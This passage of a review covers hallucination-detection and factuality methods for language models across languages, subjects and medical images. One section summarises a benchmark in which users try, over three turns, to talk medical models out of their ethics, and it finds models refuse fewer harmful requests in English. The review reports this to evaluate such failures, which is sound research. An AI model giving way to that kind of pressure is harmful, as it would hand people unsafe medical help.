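Zheng and colleagues compared their method with chain-of-verification, which prompts a model to check its draft by writing and answering questions about the draft's claims. For example, if the model writes that sotorasib targets KRAS G12D, it might then generate the question "Which KRAS mutation does sotorasib target?", answer "G12C" and correct the draft. This works only if the model's answers to the checking questions are more accurate than its draft.

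The 500 test questions were about Singaporean culture, not medicine. Language experts judged whether each answer was complete and free of factual errors. The table shows the share of Gemma-7B's answers that passed.

| Method | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in English only | 9% | 16% | 1% |
| The same with chain-of-verification | 12% | 19% | 3% |
| The same with retrieval | 53% | 50% | 30% |
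| CrossIn (fine-tuning with translated data) | 50% | 51% | 28% |
| XCoT alone | 48% | 55% | 38% |
| Full CCL-XCoT | 71% | 66% | 60% |

Llama 3.1 8B ended up at 74%, 63% and 55%. Chain-of-verification added 2 to 6 points across the two models, which is a poor result, but the starting point was very low. Over 90% of the failed Tamil answers were unrelated to the question, and a model that answers this way can't be expected to check its own answers. The paper doesn't report chain-of-verification in English, so we can't say that it worked better there.

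The comparison also favours XCoT because its training included 3,000 worked examples for each language, while the baseline's training was all in English. Some of the improvement may come from practice at answering in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. CrossIn also trains on more than one language, and it did about as well as XCoT alone in Chinese and Malay, though 10 points worse in Tamil. Such practice is less likely to explain the further 11 to 24 points that the contrastive stage added.

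An answer can fail without being false, for example if it correctly describes Singapore's "kampong spirit" but leaves out its origins. Even after all this training, Llama gave passing answers to 94% of the questions in English but only 55% in Tamil.

### A fine-tuned model that stopped referring patients

*HerHealthEval* (Albattra, Bahgat and colleagues, 2026) found a case in which a model became much more dangerous while its accuracy stayed almost the same. The study tested Qwen3.5-9B on questions about periods, hormonal problems and fertility, using 540 matched items each in English, French and Arabic. Each concern appears in six forms, including a clinical one, an anxious one and one that leaves out details the model would need. Among other things, the model had to say whether the matter was routine or the woman should see a doctor.

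The team fine-tuned the model on examples in all three languages. A missed referral is a case that the model labels as routine when it should go to a doctor.

| | English | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed referrals before fine-tuning | 71.8% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Missed referrals after fine-tuning | 71.1% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Missed referrals after correcting the labels | 59.0% | 57.2% | 55.8% |
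| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 66.7% | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning | 65.5% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Accuracy after correcting the labels | 66.3% | 67.7% | 68.4% |

After fine-tuning, the model missed 173 of the 174 referrals in French and in Arabic, yet accuracy fell by only 3 or 4 points. Most of the cases are routine, so labelling every case "routine" would give 64.4% accuracy.

Consistency was even more misleading, because it improved after fine-tuning. The model had given all six forms of a concern the same risk label 54% of the time in French and 46% in Arabic. These figures rose to 98% and 97%, and its French and Arabic verdicts agreed on 99% of items, because it had almost stopped advising anyone to see a doctor. Agreement across all three languages did fall, from 85% to 80%, which was a hint of the problem.

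The cause was a labelling mistake. A program had assigned the risk labels in the training data by searching the doctors' answers for English keywords. The team had also run it on the French and Arabic translations, where it found few of those keywords and labelled most cases as routine. They fixed this by taking each label from the English answer, copying it to the translations and retraining the model.

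The repaired model caught 74 French and 75 Arabic referrals that the faulty model had missed. It missed one referral that the faulty model had caught, which was in French. The rate of missed referrals also fell by 12 points in English, so the bad French and Arabic labels had probably been making the English results worse too.

Compared with the original model, fine-tuning with correct labels reduced the rate of missed referrals by 13 percentage points in English, 6 in French and 8 in Arabic. With only 174 cases per language, the differences between languages could be due to chance. The fine-tuned model still misses more than half of the referrals. The reference labels come from keywords rather than clinicians, so these rates are only a rough guide to how dangerous the model would be.

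The correction did not restore the model's requests for missing information. The original model identified 81% to 89% of the deliberately vague questions as needing clarification, while the corrected model identified none in any language. Fine-tuning in English alone reduced the rate to 4%, so this loss has little to do with translation. Showing the model four times as many examples of vague questions didn't help.

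### Medical models that were less safe in English

Models are not always safer in English. *JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to medical ethics when a user tries over three turns to talk them out of it. The researchers built the conversations in Japanese from the Japan Medical Association's guidelines, then ran six medical models on an English equivalent. A model passed a conversation if none of its three replies got one of the worst scores on a ten-point safety scale.

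All six models did worse in English, with an average pass rate of 12%, compared with 24% in Japanese. Yet four scored higher on English medical exams than on Japanese ones, though two of those differences were under 10 points and one was negligible. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, for instance, scored 88% on the English exam and 80% on the Japanese one, but its pass rate was 15% in English and 36% in Japanese.

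The benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmful requests and does not measure hallucination rates. Its results show that a model can have more medical knowledge in a language and still refuse fewer harmful requests in it.

Medical fine-tuning seems to be part of the problem. In Japanese, two medical versions of Qwen3 scored 1.1 and 1.6 points lower on the ten-point scale than the models they were fine-tuned from. Liu and colleagues did not report the same comparison in English, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning lowered scores more there.

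### Steering towards another language's answers

Models sometimes give different answers to the same factual question in different languages, particularly when more than one answer is defensible, as with the nationality of someone with two passports. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, Manev (2026) tried to make Gemma 3 12B answer English questions the way it answers them in German, Spanish or Bulgarian.

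The steering method starts from pairs of answers, one that the model prefers in English and one that it prefers in, say, Bulgarian. The steering vector $v$ is the average difference between the activations for the two:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h_i^{\text{Bulgarian}} - h_i^{\text{English}}\right)$$

While the model answers a new question, the method adds $m v$ to the activations $h$ at one layer, where $m$ sets the strength. Manev searched all 48 layers and 15 strengths for the best settings, which differed by language.

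The competing methods were a prompt telling the model to take the perspective of someone from the target country, and small add-on adapters trained to prefer the target language's answers. The table gives the distance between the model's answers in English and in the target language, for one of the three ways of choosing answer pairs. A distance of zero means the answers match.

| | Bulgarian | German | Spanish |
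|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.583 | 0.524 | 0.466 |
| Prompt | 0.490 | 0.396 | 0.411 |
| Steering | 0.504 | 0.436 | 0.436 |
| Adapter trained on the factual pairs | 0.501 | 0.458 | 0.462 |

Steering did nearly as well as the prompt on these questions, which Manev had selected because the answers differed between languages. But it did damage on ordinary facts. In one setting, the Bulgarian vector made the match worse for 182 subjects and better for 36, and the Spanish vector made it worse for 234 and better for 58. The prompt and the adapters had little effect on ordinary facts.

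The prompt also had a much broader effect than steering or the adapter. On separate questions about everyday customs, the prompt raised the rate at which the model chose the target country's option from 33% to 86%, while steering and the adapter left it at 33%. Manev concludes that the model already contains much of the other language's perspective and that a cue is enough to bring it out.

The experiment doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. Steering a model towards its Bulgarian answers would make it less accurate if those answers were worse, as they might well be for drug doses. The experiment is still a useful warning for anyone planning to steer a medical model, because a vector tuned on a small set of problem questions can spoil answers that were fine before.

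### Anchoring other languages to the English truth signal

Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, started from a measure of whether a model "believes" a statement. They compute how likely the model is to produce the statement after a prompt describing true statements, and again after one describing false statements. The evidence for the statement is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

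$$E = \ln q_{\text{true}} - \ln q_{\text{false}}$$

A positive $E$ means the statement fits better among true statements than among false ones. In English, $E$ separates the two fairly well, but it does so much less well in Hindi and Thai.

To improve it, the team fine-tuned small models on pairs of translated statements, so that $E$ in Hindi moved towards the original model's $E$ for the same statement in English. Suppose the two log-likelihoods are −2.0 and −2.6 in English, so $E = 0.6$, and −3.1 and −3.0 in Hindi, so $E = -0.1$. Training pushes the Hindi difference towards 0.6, but the model can still assign lower likelihoods to Hindi text overall. The training needs translations but no labels marking which statements are true.

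For Qwen-3.5-4B, the AUROC on held-out statements rose from 57.0 to 70.5 in Hindi and from 85.0 to 87.4 in German, compared with 87.9 in English. Matching both log-likelihoods to the English ones, instead of just their difference, did not change the AUROC in Hindi and lowered it to 75.9 in German. The smaller Qwen-3.5-2B gained only 5.7 points in Hindi, reaching 57.1, which is still close to guessing.

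Srey and colleagues also asked the 4B model for biographies of 50 people and used a model judge to check the claims. In Hindi, the training raised the share of correct claims from 27.5% to 32.9% and the average number of correct claims per biography from 3.2 to 3.6. Matching both log-likelihoods raised the share almost as much, to 32.4%, but mainly because the model wrote less. Its biographies contained only 2.7 correct claims on average.

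Two thirds of the claims in the improved Hindi biographies were still wrong, and the method can improve Hindi answers only where the model is right in English. If the model's English output states that cold air causes pneumonia, this training would lead it to output the same claim in Hindi.

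## Tests of the same methods outside medicine

A factuality method can fail on a new subject even when the text is still in English. One reason is that some subjects need very precise answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a finance question whose answer was "December 15, 2022". The model's false answer changed only the year, to 2021. A detector that compares meanings has to treat those two dates as different without also treating correct but less precise answers as different.

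Other questions have several right answers. For example, the accepted answers to a question about the number of jurors in a criminal trial include 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction. If a model answers 6 in one sample and 12 in the next, a detector that measures disagreement will rate it as unreliable, though both answers can be right.

Facts also go out of date at different speeds. Anatomy hardly changes, but a court can overturn a precedent in a day and a news story can change by the hour. A model may repeat an outdated fact in every sample, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. Retrieval helps only if the search finds the newer document and the model uses it instead of the older one.

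### Semantic entropy by subject

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biomedical questions, trivia, general knowledge, Google queries and school maths problems. The models answered without source passages, because they made too few errors to study when given the passages. Semantic entropy's AUROC averaged 0.79 and stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

The researchers compared semantic entropy with a probe trained on labelled answers, using the model's final activations. The probe averaged 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from one of the other four sets. Semantic entropy avoids that problem because it needs no training.

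Results differ between subjects, which the average does not show. A later rerun of the same five question sets gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for two of the same models, with a margin of about 0.03 on each figure.

| Questions | Llama 2 70B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical (BioASQ) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Google queries (NQ-Open) | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| General knowledge (SQuAD) | 0.66 | 0.66 |
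| School maths (SVAMP) | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Biomedical questions were among the easiest for semantic entropy, so a medical test in English may overstate how well it works on other subjects. The Llama scores average only 0.70, perhaps partly because the rerun clustered answers with a small entailment model instead of GPT-3.5. The ranking of methods also changed. With Llama, the P(True) self-check beat semantic entropy on four of the five sets and scored 0.86 on the biomedical one.

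Newer comparisons are less favourable. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 non-medical datasets, using four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The probe is SAPLMA, a classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

| Task | Semantic entropy | Probe trained on the same dataset |
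|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 62 | 78 |
| Answers from retrieved documents | 58 | 75 |
| Maths | 56 | 78 |
| Theorem-based science | 59 | 74 |
| Writing code | 61 | 67 |

The probe had an advantage because it trained on 60% of each dataset before the test, so the comparison doesn't test whether it transfers to new datasets. A law firm with no labelled answers couldn't reproduce that result. Semantic entropy also had only five samples per question, half the number Farquhar and colleagues used.

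These scores are also odd because none of the roughly 500 in the benchmark's main results is below 50, although dozens are within a few points of it. Detectors that are close to guessing should score below 50 about as often as above it. Li and colleagues may have scored each detector in whichever direction gave the higher result, which would raise the weakest scores and hide any detector that ranks answers backwards.

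In *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), three of the six detectors tested on models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, including semantic entropy, ranked answers backwards, giving higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to false ones. The study is small, with 200 answers in each of three subject areas, and the highest base error rate was 37 times the lowest. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the lowest was at most 2.7%, or five false answers out of 200. An AUROC based on so few false answers is a very imprecise measure of a detector's performance.

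### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) lists confident errors as a general weakness of detectors based on uncertainty. How much this weakens semantic entropy depends on how often a model repeats the same error in every sample.

Suppose that a share $p$ of the false answers have zero entropy. In the best case, every true answer also has zero entropy. The remaining false answers then rank above all the true ones, while the repeated errors tie with them and earn half credit, so

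$$\text{AUROC} \le (1-p) + \frac{p}{2} = 1 - \frac{p}{2}$$

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations on SQuAD. If no other hallucinations had zero entropy, the ceiling would be 0.94. Pawar and colleagues at the bank BNY found much higher shares. All the samples fell into a single cluster for 39% of the hallucinations on ambiguous questions and for 99% on summaries of invented financial texts, so the ceilings are about 0.81 and 0.51, respectively.

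Their results for GPT-5.4 include 200 finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

| Material | Semantic entropy | Graded version | Token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law facts | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Financial summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Ambiguous questions | 0.623 | 0.629 | 0.630 |
| Questions needing several facts | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.709 |
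| Reading comprehension | 0.481 | 0.549 | 0.745 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Semantic entropy did no better than guessing on finance and law facts. This result is only partly evidence against the original method, because Pawar and colleagues clustered the answers differently. They turned each answer into an embedding and merged answers whose embeddings were similar enough. Two sentences that differ only in a year or an amount have very similar embeddings, so a true figure and a false one can end up in the same cluster. The original method's entailment check would be more likely to separate them.

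The graded version's results support this explanation. It uses the same embeddings but keeps the degree of similarity instead of assigning each answer to a cluster. On cheques it scored 0.774, while the clustered version scored exactly 0.5, so the samples evidently differed and the clustering discarded the difference. On finance and law facts the graded version hardly helped, which suggests that GPT-5.4 often repeated the same wrong date or amount.

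The token-confidence method did better there. For GPT-5.4, it measured how much the model's average confidence in its own words varied across the ten samples. It needs no labelled answers for training, but someone still has to choose a cut-off using examples from the same subject. With 200 or fewer questions in each set, the best method's margin of error always overlapped with at least one other method's.

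### Probes trained on one subject and tested on another

Researchers can test trained probes more directly by fitting a probe on one subject and running it on another. Orgad and colleagues tested probes this way across several question-answering and reasoning tasks in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024). Their probes found signs of error within a task but transferred poorly to other tasks, and mostly to those that needed similar skills. Where a probe seemed to transfer, the model's ordinary output probabilities often worked about as well.

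Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the exercise with individual neurons. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict its errors on trivia. To find such neurons, Vaddi and Vaddi gave each one a score,

$$\text{score}_j = a_j \times \lVert w_j \rVert$$

where $a_j$ is how strongly neuron $j$ fires and $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the size of its outgoing weights. They then trained a classifier on these scores, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero, so it ends up using only a few neurons.

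They did this for six subjects and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then tested every classifier on every subject. The table shows the average AUROC, with the training subject on the left.

| | General | Law | Finance | Science | Morals | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | **0.861** | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Law | 0.525 | **0.796** | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
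| Finance | 0.526 | 0.595 | **0.811** | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | **0.802** | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Morals | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | **0.846** | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | **0.585** |

The average was 0.783 within a subject and 0.563 across subjects. Vaddi and Vaddi describe this as losing about 28% of the detector's discriminative power, but they measure from zero. A detector that scores 0.5 is useless, and measured from there the loss is 78%. All five models showed a large drop, so changing the subject harms this kind of detector about as much as switching from English to Urdu harmed the probes in the capitals experiment.

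Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different subject areas. But the form of the answer changed along with the subject area, which could be a simpler explanation for the difference.

The trivia questions required free-text answers, the finance task was to identify the sentiment of a sentence, and the law and science questions were multiple choice. Only law and science showed substantial transfer in both directions (0.698 and 0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to shared logical reasoning, but the shared answer format would also explain it. Transfer between languages was also unusually good for exam questions answered with a letter. In CrossHallu, where both Arabic question sets required written answers, changing the questions reduced performance less than changing the language did.

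In a different experiment, switching off the same neurons changed the rate of false answers within a subject by about 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The neurons help to predict errors, but adjusting them doesn't prevent errors even in the subject they came from, so there was no gain that could transfer to other subjects.

*Semantic Entropy Probes* includes a test of transfer to medicine. It compared probes trained to predict whether an answer is correct with probes trained to predict semantic entropy. The two did about equally well on familiar question sets. On sets left out of training, the entropy probes had an AUROC 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and answer length. The gap was especially large on the biomedical set for Llama 2 7B.

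One likely reason is that a correctness probe can learn which topics a model is bad at, which doesn't help when the topics change. The biomedical result needs some caution because that set was the only one with many yes/no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and are easier to guess. A probe could therefore score well partly by recognizing the type of question. The experiment also doesn't show how a probe trained only on medicine would do elsewhere, because the biomedical questions were always mixed with others in training.

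Transfer can also succeed. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one collection of answers based on documents and tested them on another. On question answering, the probes scored between 0.837 and 0.943, and three of the four did better than on their original data. They scored between 0.682 and 0.804 on dialogue, which the training data didn't include, and lower still on summaries. A shared task seems to help but doesn't guarantee transfer.

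### Retrieval in commercial legal research tools

Law is a demanding test for retrieval because an answer must cite a real case that is still valid and supports the point. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025), a Stanford-led study, used 202 legal questions to test three commercial products that search legal databases before answering, and GPT-4 without retrieval. Some questions concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, and some contained a false premise. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

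GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on about 17% each. Retrieval therefore seems to help in law, but many errors remain and the benefit varies widely between products.

These differences don't measure the effect of retrieval alone, because the products may also use different models and instructions. A product can also keep its hallucination rate low by not answering. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, while Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately.

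The errors show that finding a relevant document isn't enough. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test as the current standard for abortion restrictions, though the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022. The older cases are real and relevant, so a search will keep finding them. Ask Practical Law AI accepted a user's false claim that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the decision legalizing same-sex marriage. The false claim resembles the invented details in the medical prompts, and a larger database wouldn't by itself stop a tool from accepting a false premise.

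### The "hallucination rate" on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, covers subjects including health, law and software. It gives models the option of declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions not answered correctly on which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{all questions not answered correctly}}$$

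The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model either got wrong or declined, so a model with a lower rate can still give more false answers. Suppose that one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4. Its rate is 6/10, or 60%. Another gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its rate is only 12/60, or 20%, but it gives twice as many false answers.

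Ranking models by this rate doesn't test any method. A cautionary prompt might lower a model's rate by making it decline to answer more often, but checking whether a gain on health questions carried over to law would require scores for each subject with and without the prompt.

### News questions in 14 languages

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC tested finished products on news, where facts change quickly. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages. Journalists rated about 3,000 answers.

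The evaluators found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. One assistant still named Francis as the current pope months after his death. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

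An accurate answer with a missing source could count as a significant problem, so the 45% isn't a hallucination rate. The broadcasters found similar failings across languages and countries, but the languages were mostly European, so the result can't be extended to Hausa or Amharic. The study measured how often these products failed their users in late 2025. It didn't compare the assistants with and without web search, so it can't show how many errors the search prevented or whether it prevented fewer in some languages.

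## Experiments with medical images

A model answering a question about a scan can misread the image as well as reason wrongly about it. In a vision-language model, an image encoder usually cuts the image into patches and turns each one into an image token, a list of numbers that the language model can process like a word. The language model processes these tokens together with the question and generates its answer one token at a time. Because it learned to generate text mostly from other text, it can produce the usual phrases of a radiology report even if nothing in the image supports them.

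Semantic entropy and a decoding method called DoLa were developed for text, so they have to transfer to images. Visual contrastive decoding, OPERA and PAI already handle images, but they were developed for everyday photographs and have to transfer to X-rays.

### Misreading, missing knowledge and ignored history

Chang, Kass-Hout and colleagues (2025), in *MEDHEVAL*, distinguish three causes of hallucination:

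- The model misreads the image. In one example, it describes a spleen and an enlarged heart that the chest X-ray doesn't show.
- The model lacks medical knowledge. It correctly describes consolidation, where something other than air fills part of the lung, but wrongly gives asthma as a possible cause.
- The model ignores the patient's context, such as a history of pneumonia that could explain a shadow on the lung.

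The MedHEval benchmark has 15,976 question-answer pairs. About 9,700 of them test image reading, 4,300 knowledge and 2,000 context. GPT-4 wrote the questions from radiology reports and other records, without seeing the images.

The categories overlap. One "knowledge" question asks whether the image shows mild to moderate pulmonary oedema, which mostly requires reading the image. A "context" question asks whether a shadow in the right lung is likely to be related to the patient's pneumonia, given a history of pneumonia in the left lung. The benchmark's answer is yes, which a doctor might dispute. The question also describes the X-ray, so a model could answer it without looking at the image.

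### Four decoding methods, step by step

All four methods change how a model chooses its next token without retraining it. Like probes and steering, they need access to the model's internals.

DoLa compares the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation:

1. It reads the model's next-token predictions from the last layer, as usual, and also from several early layers.
2. It picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's.
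3. It scores each plausible token by $\ln p_{\text{last}} - \ln p_{\text{early}}$, the rise in its log-probability between the two layers.

The theory is that early layers favour common words and that factual knowledge comes in later. Suppose the probability of "normal" rises from 0.25 in an early layer to 0.40 in the last, and that of "pneumothorax" from 0.02 to 0.30. DoLa scores each word by the natural log of the ratio between its two probabilities, which gives 0.47 for "normal" and 2.71 for "pneumothorax". It therefore chooses "pneumothorax", although the last layer gives "normal" a higher probability.

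Visual contrastive decoding runs the model twice, once on the image and once on a copy blurred with random noise. If $\ell$ is the model's raw score for a token, the new score is

$$(1+\alpha)\,\ell(\text{image}) - \alpha\,\ell(\text{noisy image})$$

where $\alpha$ is usually 1. Suppose that "cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart) scores 2.2 on the image and 2.1 on the noisy copy, while "effusion" (fluid around the lung) scores 2.0 and 1.0. The new scores are 2.3 and 3.0, so the method switches to "effusion", the word that depended more on the image. A plausibility constraint first discards any token whose original probability is less than a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the top token's.

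OPERA modifies beam search, which extends several partial answers in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. It is based on the observation that hallucinations often occur after new tokens attend mainly to one earlier token in the answer.

1. OPERA extends the partial answers, five of them in MedHEval.
2. It measures how strongly the latest tokens in each one focus on a single earlier token.
3. It lowers the score of partial answers with a strong focus of this kind.
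4. If the pattern persists, it goes back to that earlier token and tries a different continuation.

PAI makes the model rely more on the image. It increases the attention scores for image tokens by a fixed proportion in most layers. It then runs the model again without the image, multiplies the normal token scores by 1.1 and subtracts 0.1 times the text-only scores.

### Chest X-rays and mixed scans

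Chang and colleagues tested 11 models and applied seven methods to four of them: LLaVA-Med, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and two sizes of the general model LLaVA-NeXT. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for current ones. The other three methods also use contrast. M3ID compares predictions with and without the image, while AvisC and DAMRO use image tokens that attract unusually high attention.

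The table shows the two medical models' accuracy on closed questions (yes/no or multiple choice) about images, and each method's gain in points. The mixed set includes X-rays, CT and MRI.

| Method | LLaVA-Med, chest X-rays | LLaVA-Med, mixed | LLaVA-Med-1.5, chest X-rays | LLaVA-Med-1.5, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 69.8% | 49.9% | 68.4% | 49.9% |
| OPERA | +3.4 | +0.6 | +5.8 | +1.5 |
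| PAI | +2.8 | +0.8 | +4.7 | +1.5 |
| DoLa | +2.5 | +0.6 | +3.0 | +0.4 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | −0.1 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| AvisC | +1.4 | −0.3 | −1.9 | 0.0 |
| M3ID | −0.7 | +0.8 | −1.7 | 0.0 |
| DAMRO | +0.2 | +0.2 | −3.0 | −0.9 |

On chest X-rays, OPERA raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy from 0.684 to 0.742, while visual contrastive decoding lowered it to 0.672. With 5,587 questions, OPERA's gain is too large to be chance, though the small loss could be. On mixed scans, both medical models started with much lower accuracy, and no method added more than 1.5 points to either. Low starting accuracy had left room for larger gains from retrieval in Basque and Kazakh, but it did not do so here.

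The general models responded differently. AvisC gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-NeXT its largest gain on mixed scans, from 49.4% to 52.7%. DoLa lowered the 13-billion-parameter version from 51.0% to 45.3%, so its success on the medical models doesn't show that a text method transfers reliably to images. Chang and colleagues left OPERA out of the LLaVA-NeXT tests because it needed too much memory.

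MedHEval shows whether a method brought a gain on medical images. It contains no everyday images, so it can't show how much of the method's original gain remained.

### Reports that find more and invent more

Chang and colleagues also had the models write reports for 490 chest X-rays. A program looked for 14 standard labels, such as pneumonia and fracture, in each generated report and in the radiologist's. If $G$ is the set of findings in the generated report and $S$ the set in the real one, then

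$$\text{invented share} = \frac{|G - S|}{|G|}$$

For example, a model might report an enlarged heart, oedema and pneumonia when the radiologist reported an enlarged heart, oedema and a fracture. One of the model's three findings is invented, so its share of invented findings is 33%. Its recall, the share of real findings it reported, is 67%. A model can lower the first figure by reporting fewer findings, so the two figures need to be read together.

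| Method | LLaVA-Med, recall | LLaVA-Med, invented | LLaVA-Med-1.5, recall | LLaVA-Med-1.5, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 20.9% | 13.3% | 19.7% |
| OPERA | 27.6% | 16.4% | 19.1% | 21.0% |
| PAI | 29.5% | 27.3% | 7.8% | 24.1% |
| DoLa | 29.0% | 24.3% | 6.3% | 23.9% |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 24.2% | 20.2% | 14.0% | 21.1% |
| AvisC | 31.3% | 22.2% | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| DAMRO | 31.2% | 19.3% | 14.9% | 18.3% |

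With PAI, DoLa or AvisC, LLaVA-Med reported more of the radiologist's findings but also more invented ones. With PAI or DoLa, LLaVA-Med-1.5 reported fewer of the radiologist's findings and more invented ones, although both methods had improved its answers to closed questions.

DAMRO improved both figures for both models, although it had lowered LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy on closed questions. Its improvements on LLaVA-Med-1.5 were under 2 points, which could be due to chance with 490 reports. OPERA clearly improved LLaVA-Med's reports, but its usual settings produced nonsense on LLaVA-Med-1.5, so the team had to change them.

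Reports may be harder than short answers because the image has less influence as the text gets longer. In *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the image raised the log-probability of each token in descriptions of everyday photographs. For LLaVA, the average increase fell from 0.39 in the first half of the description to 0.07 in the second.

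### Medical knowledge and patient history

The methods helped less when the model had read the image correctly but lacked the medical knowledge. On closed knowledge questions, only OPERA consistently improved the two LLaVA-Med models, and PAI did not help. This makes sense, since focusing more on an X-ray doesn't give a model missing knowledge, such as what causes consolidation.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored written answers to knowledge questions for hallucination, from 0 (none) to 5. PAI lowered LLaVA-Med's average from 1.92 to 1.76, and OPERA lowered LLaVA-Med-1.5's from 1.76 to 1.58. Most of the other methods left the scores unchanged or made them worse.

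Even these small gains are uncertain. The unmodified LLaVA-NeXT 7B scores 2.02 in one of the paper's tables and 2.18 in another, a difference about as large as the gains. The judge's scores correlated well with human scores (0.83), but on only 50 answers.

All seven methods lowered LLaVA-Med's accuracy on questions about the patient's context, but OPERA, PAI and DoLa slightly raised LLaVA-Med-1.5's accuracy. PAI could plausibly lower accuracy on these questions because it reduces the influence of the text, which includes the patient's history.

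GPT-4o and LLaVA-NeXT 13B each got more than 80% of the context questions right without any factuality method, and most medical models did worse. Chang and colleagues suggest that medical fine-tuning weakened the models' reasoning, but that explanation is untested, as is the one in the Hausa study.

### Comparison with plain beam search

MedHEval does not test beam search alone, so some of OPERA's gain may come from keeping five partial answers rather than from its attention penalty. The comparison could also favour other methods if the unmodified model sampled its answers, drawing each token at random according to its probability. MedHEval reports two BLEU scores, 12.98 and 12.14, for the unmodified LLaVA-Med-1.5 on the same questions. BLEU measures word overlap with the reference answers, so the model's answers apparently varied between runs, as sampled answers do.

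*Enhancing Medical Large Vision-Language Models via Alignment Distillation* (Chang, Wang and Ma, 2026) included the missing comparison. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Med-1.5 and HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and tested the same seven methods alongside beam search and greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. LLaVA-Med-1.5 answered 84.7% of closed chest X-ray questions correctly with both greedy decoding and OPERA, and 84.8% with beam search. DoLa's scores matched those of greedy decoding on seven of the eight question sets.

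In report writing, OPERA scored slightly below plain beam search on RaTEScore, which measures agreement on medical content, for both models and both sets of X-rays. These models had been fine-tuned, so OPERA might still help the original LLaVA-Med-1.5. But the result shows that the attention penalty may not have caused the 5.8-point gain in MedHEval.

Results on everyday images are similar. Zhao and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. When the absent objects were chosen at random, accuracy was 82.9% with sampling, 86.7% with beam search and 88.1% with OPERA. When the absent objects were ones that often appear in similar scenes, accuracy was 77.5%, 83.6% and 82.6%, respectively. Beam search accounts for most of OPERA's improvement over sampling in the easier test and all of it in the harder one.

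### MedAlign

Chang, Wang and Ma's own method, MedAlign, changes the model through fine-tuning. It uses UniMed-CLIP, an image encoder trained on medical images and text, as a teacher. The training adds two penalties to the usual one for predicting the wrong words:

- One compares how similar each pair of image patches looks to the teacher and to the model. If two patches of liver have a similarity of 0.9 for the teacher and 0.4 for the model, that pair adds $(0.9-0.4)^2 = 0.25$ to the average penalty.
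- The other grows as the model's attention to the parts of the image departs from the teacher's.

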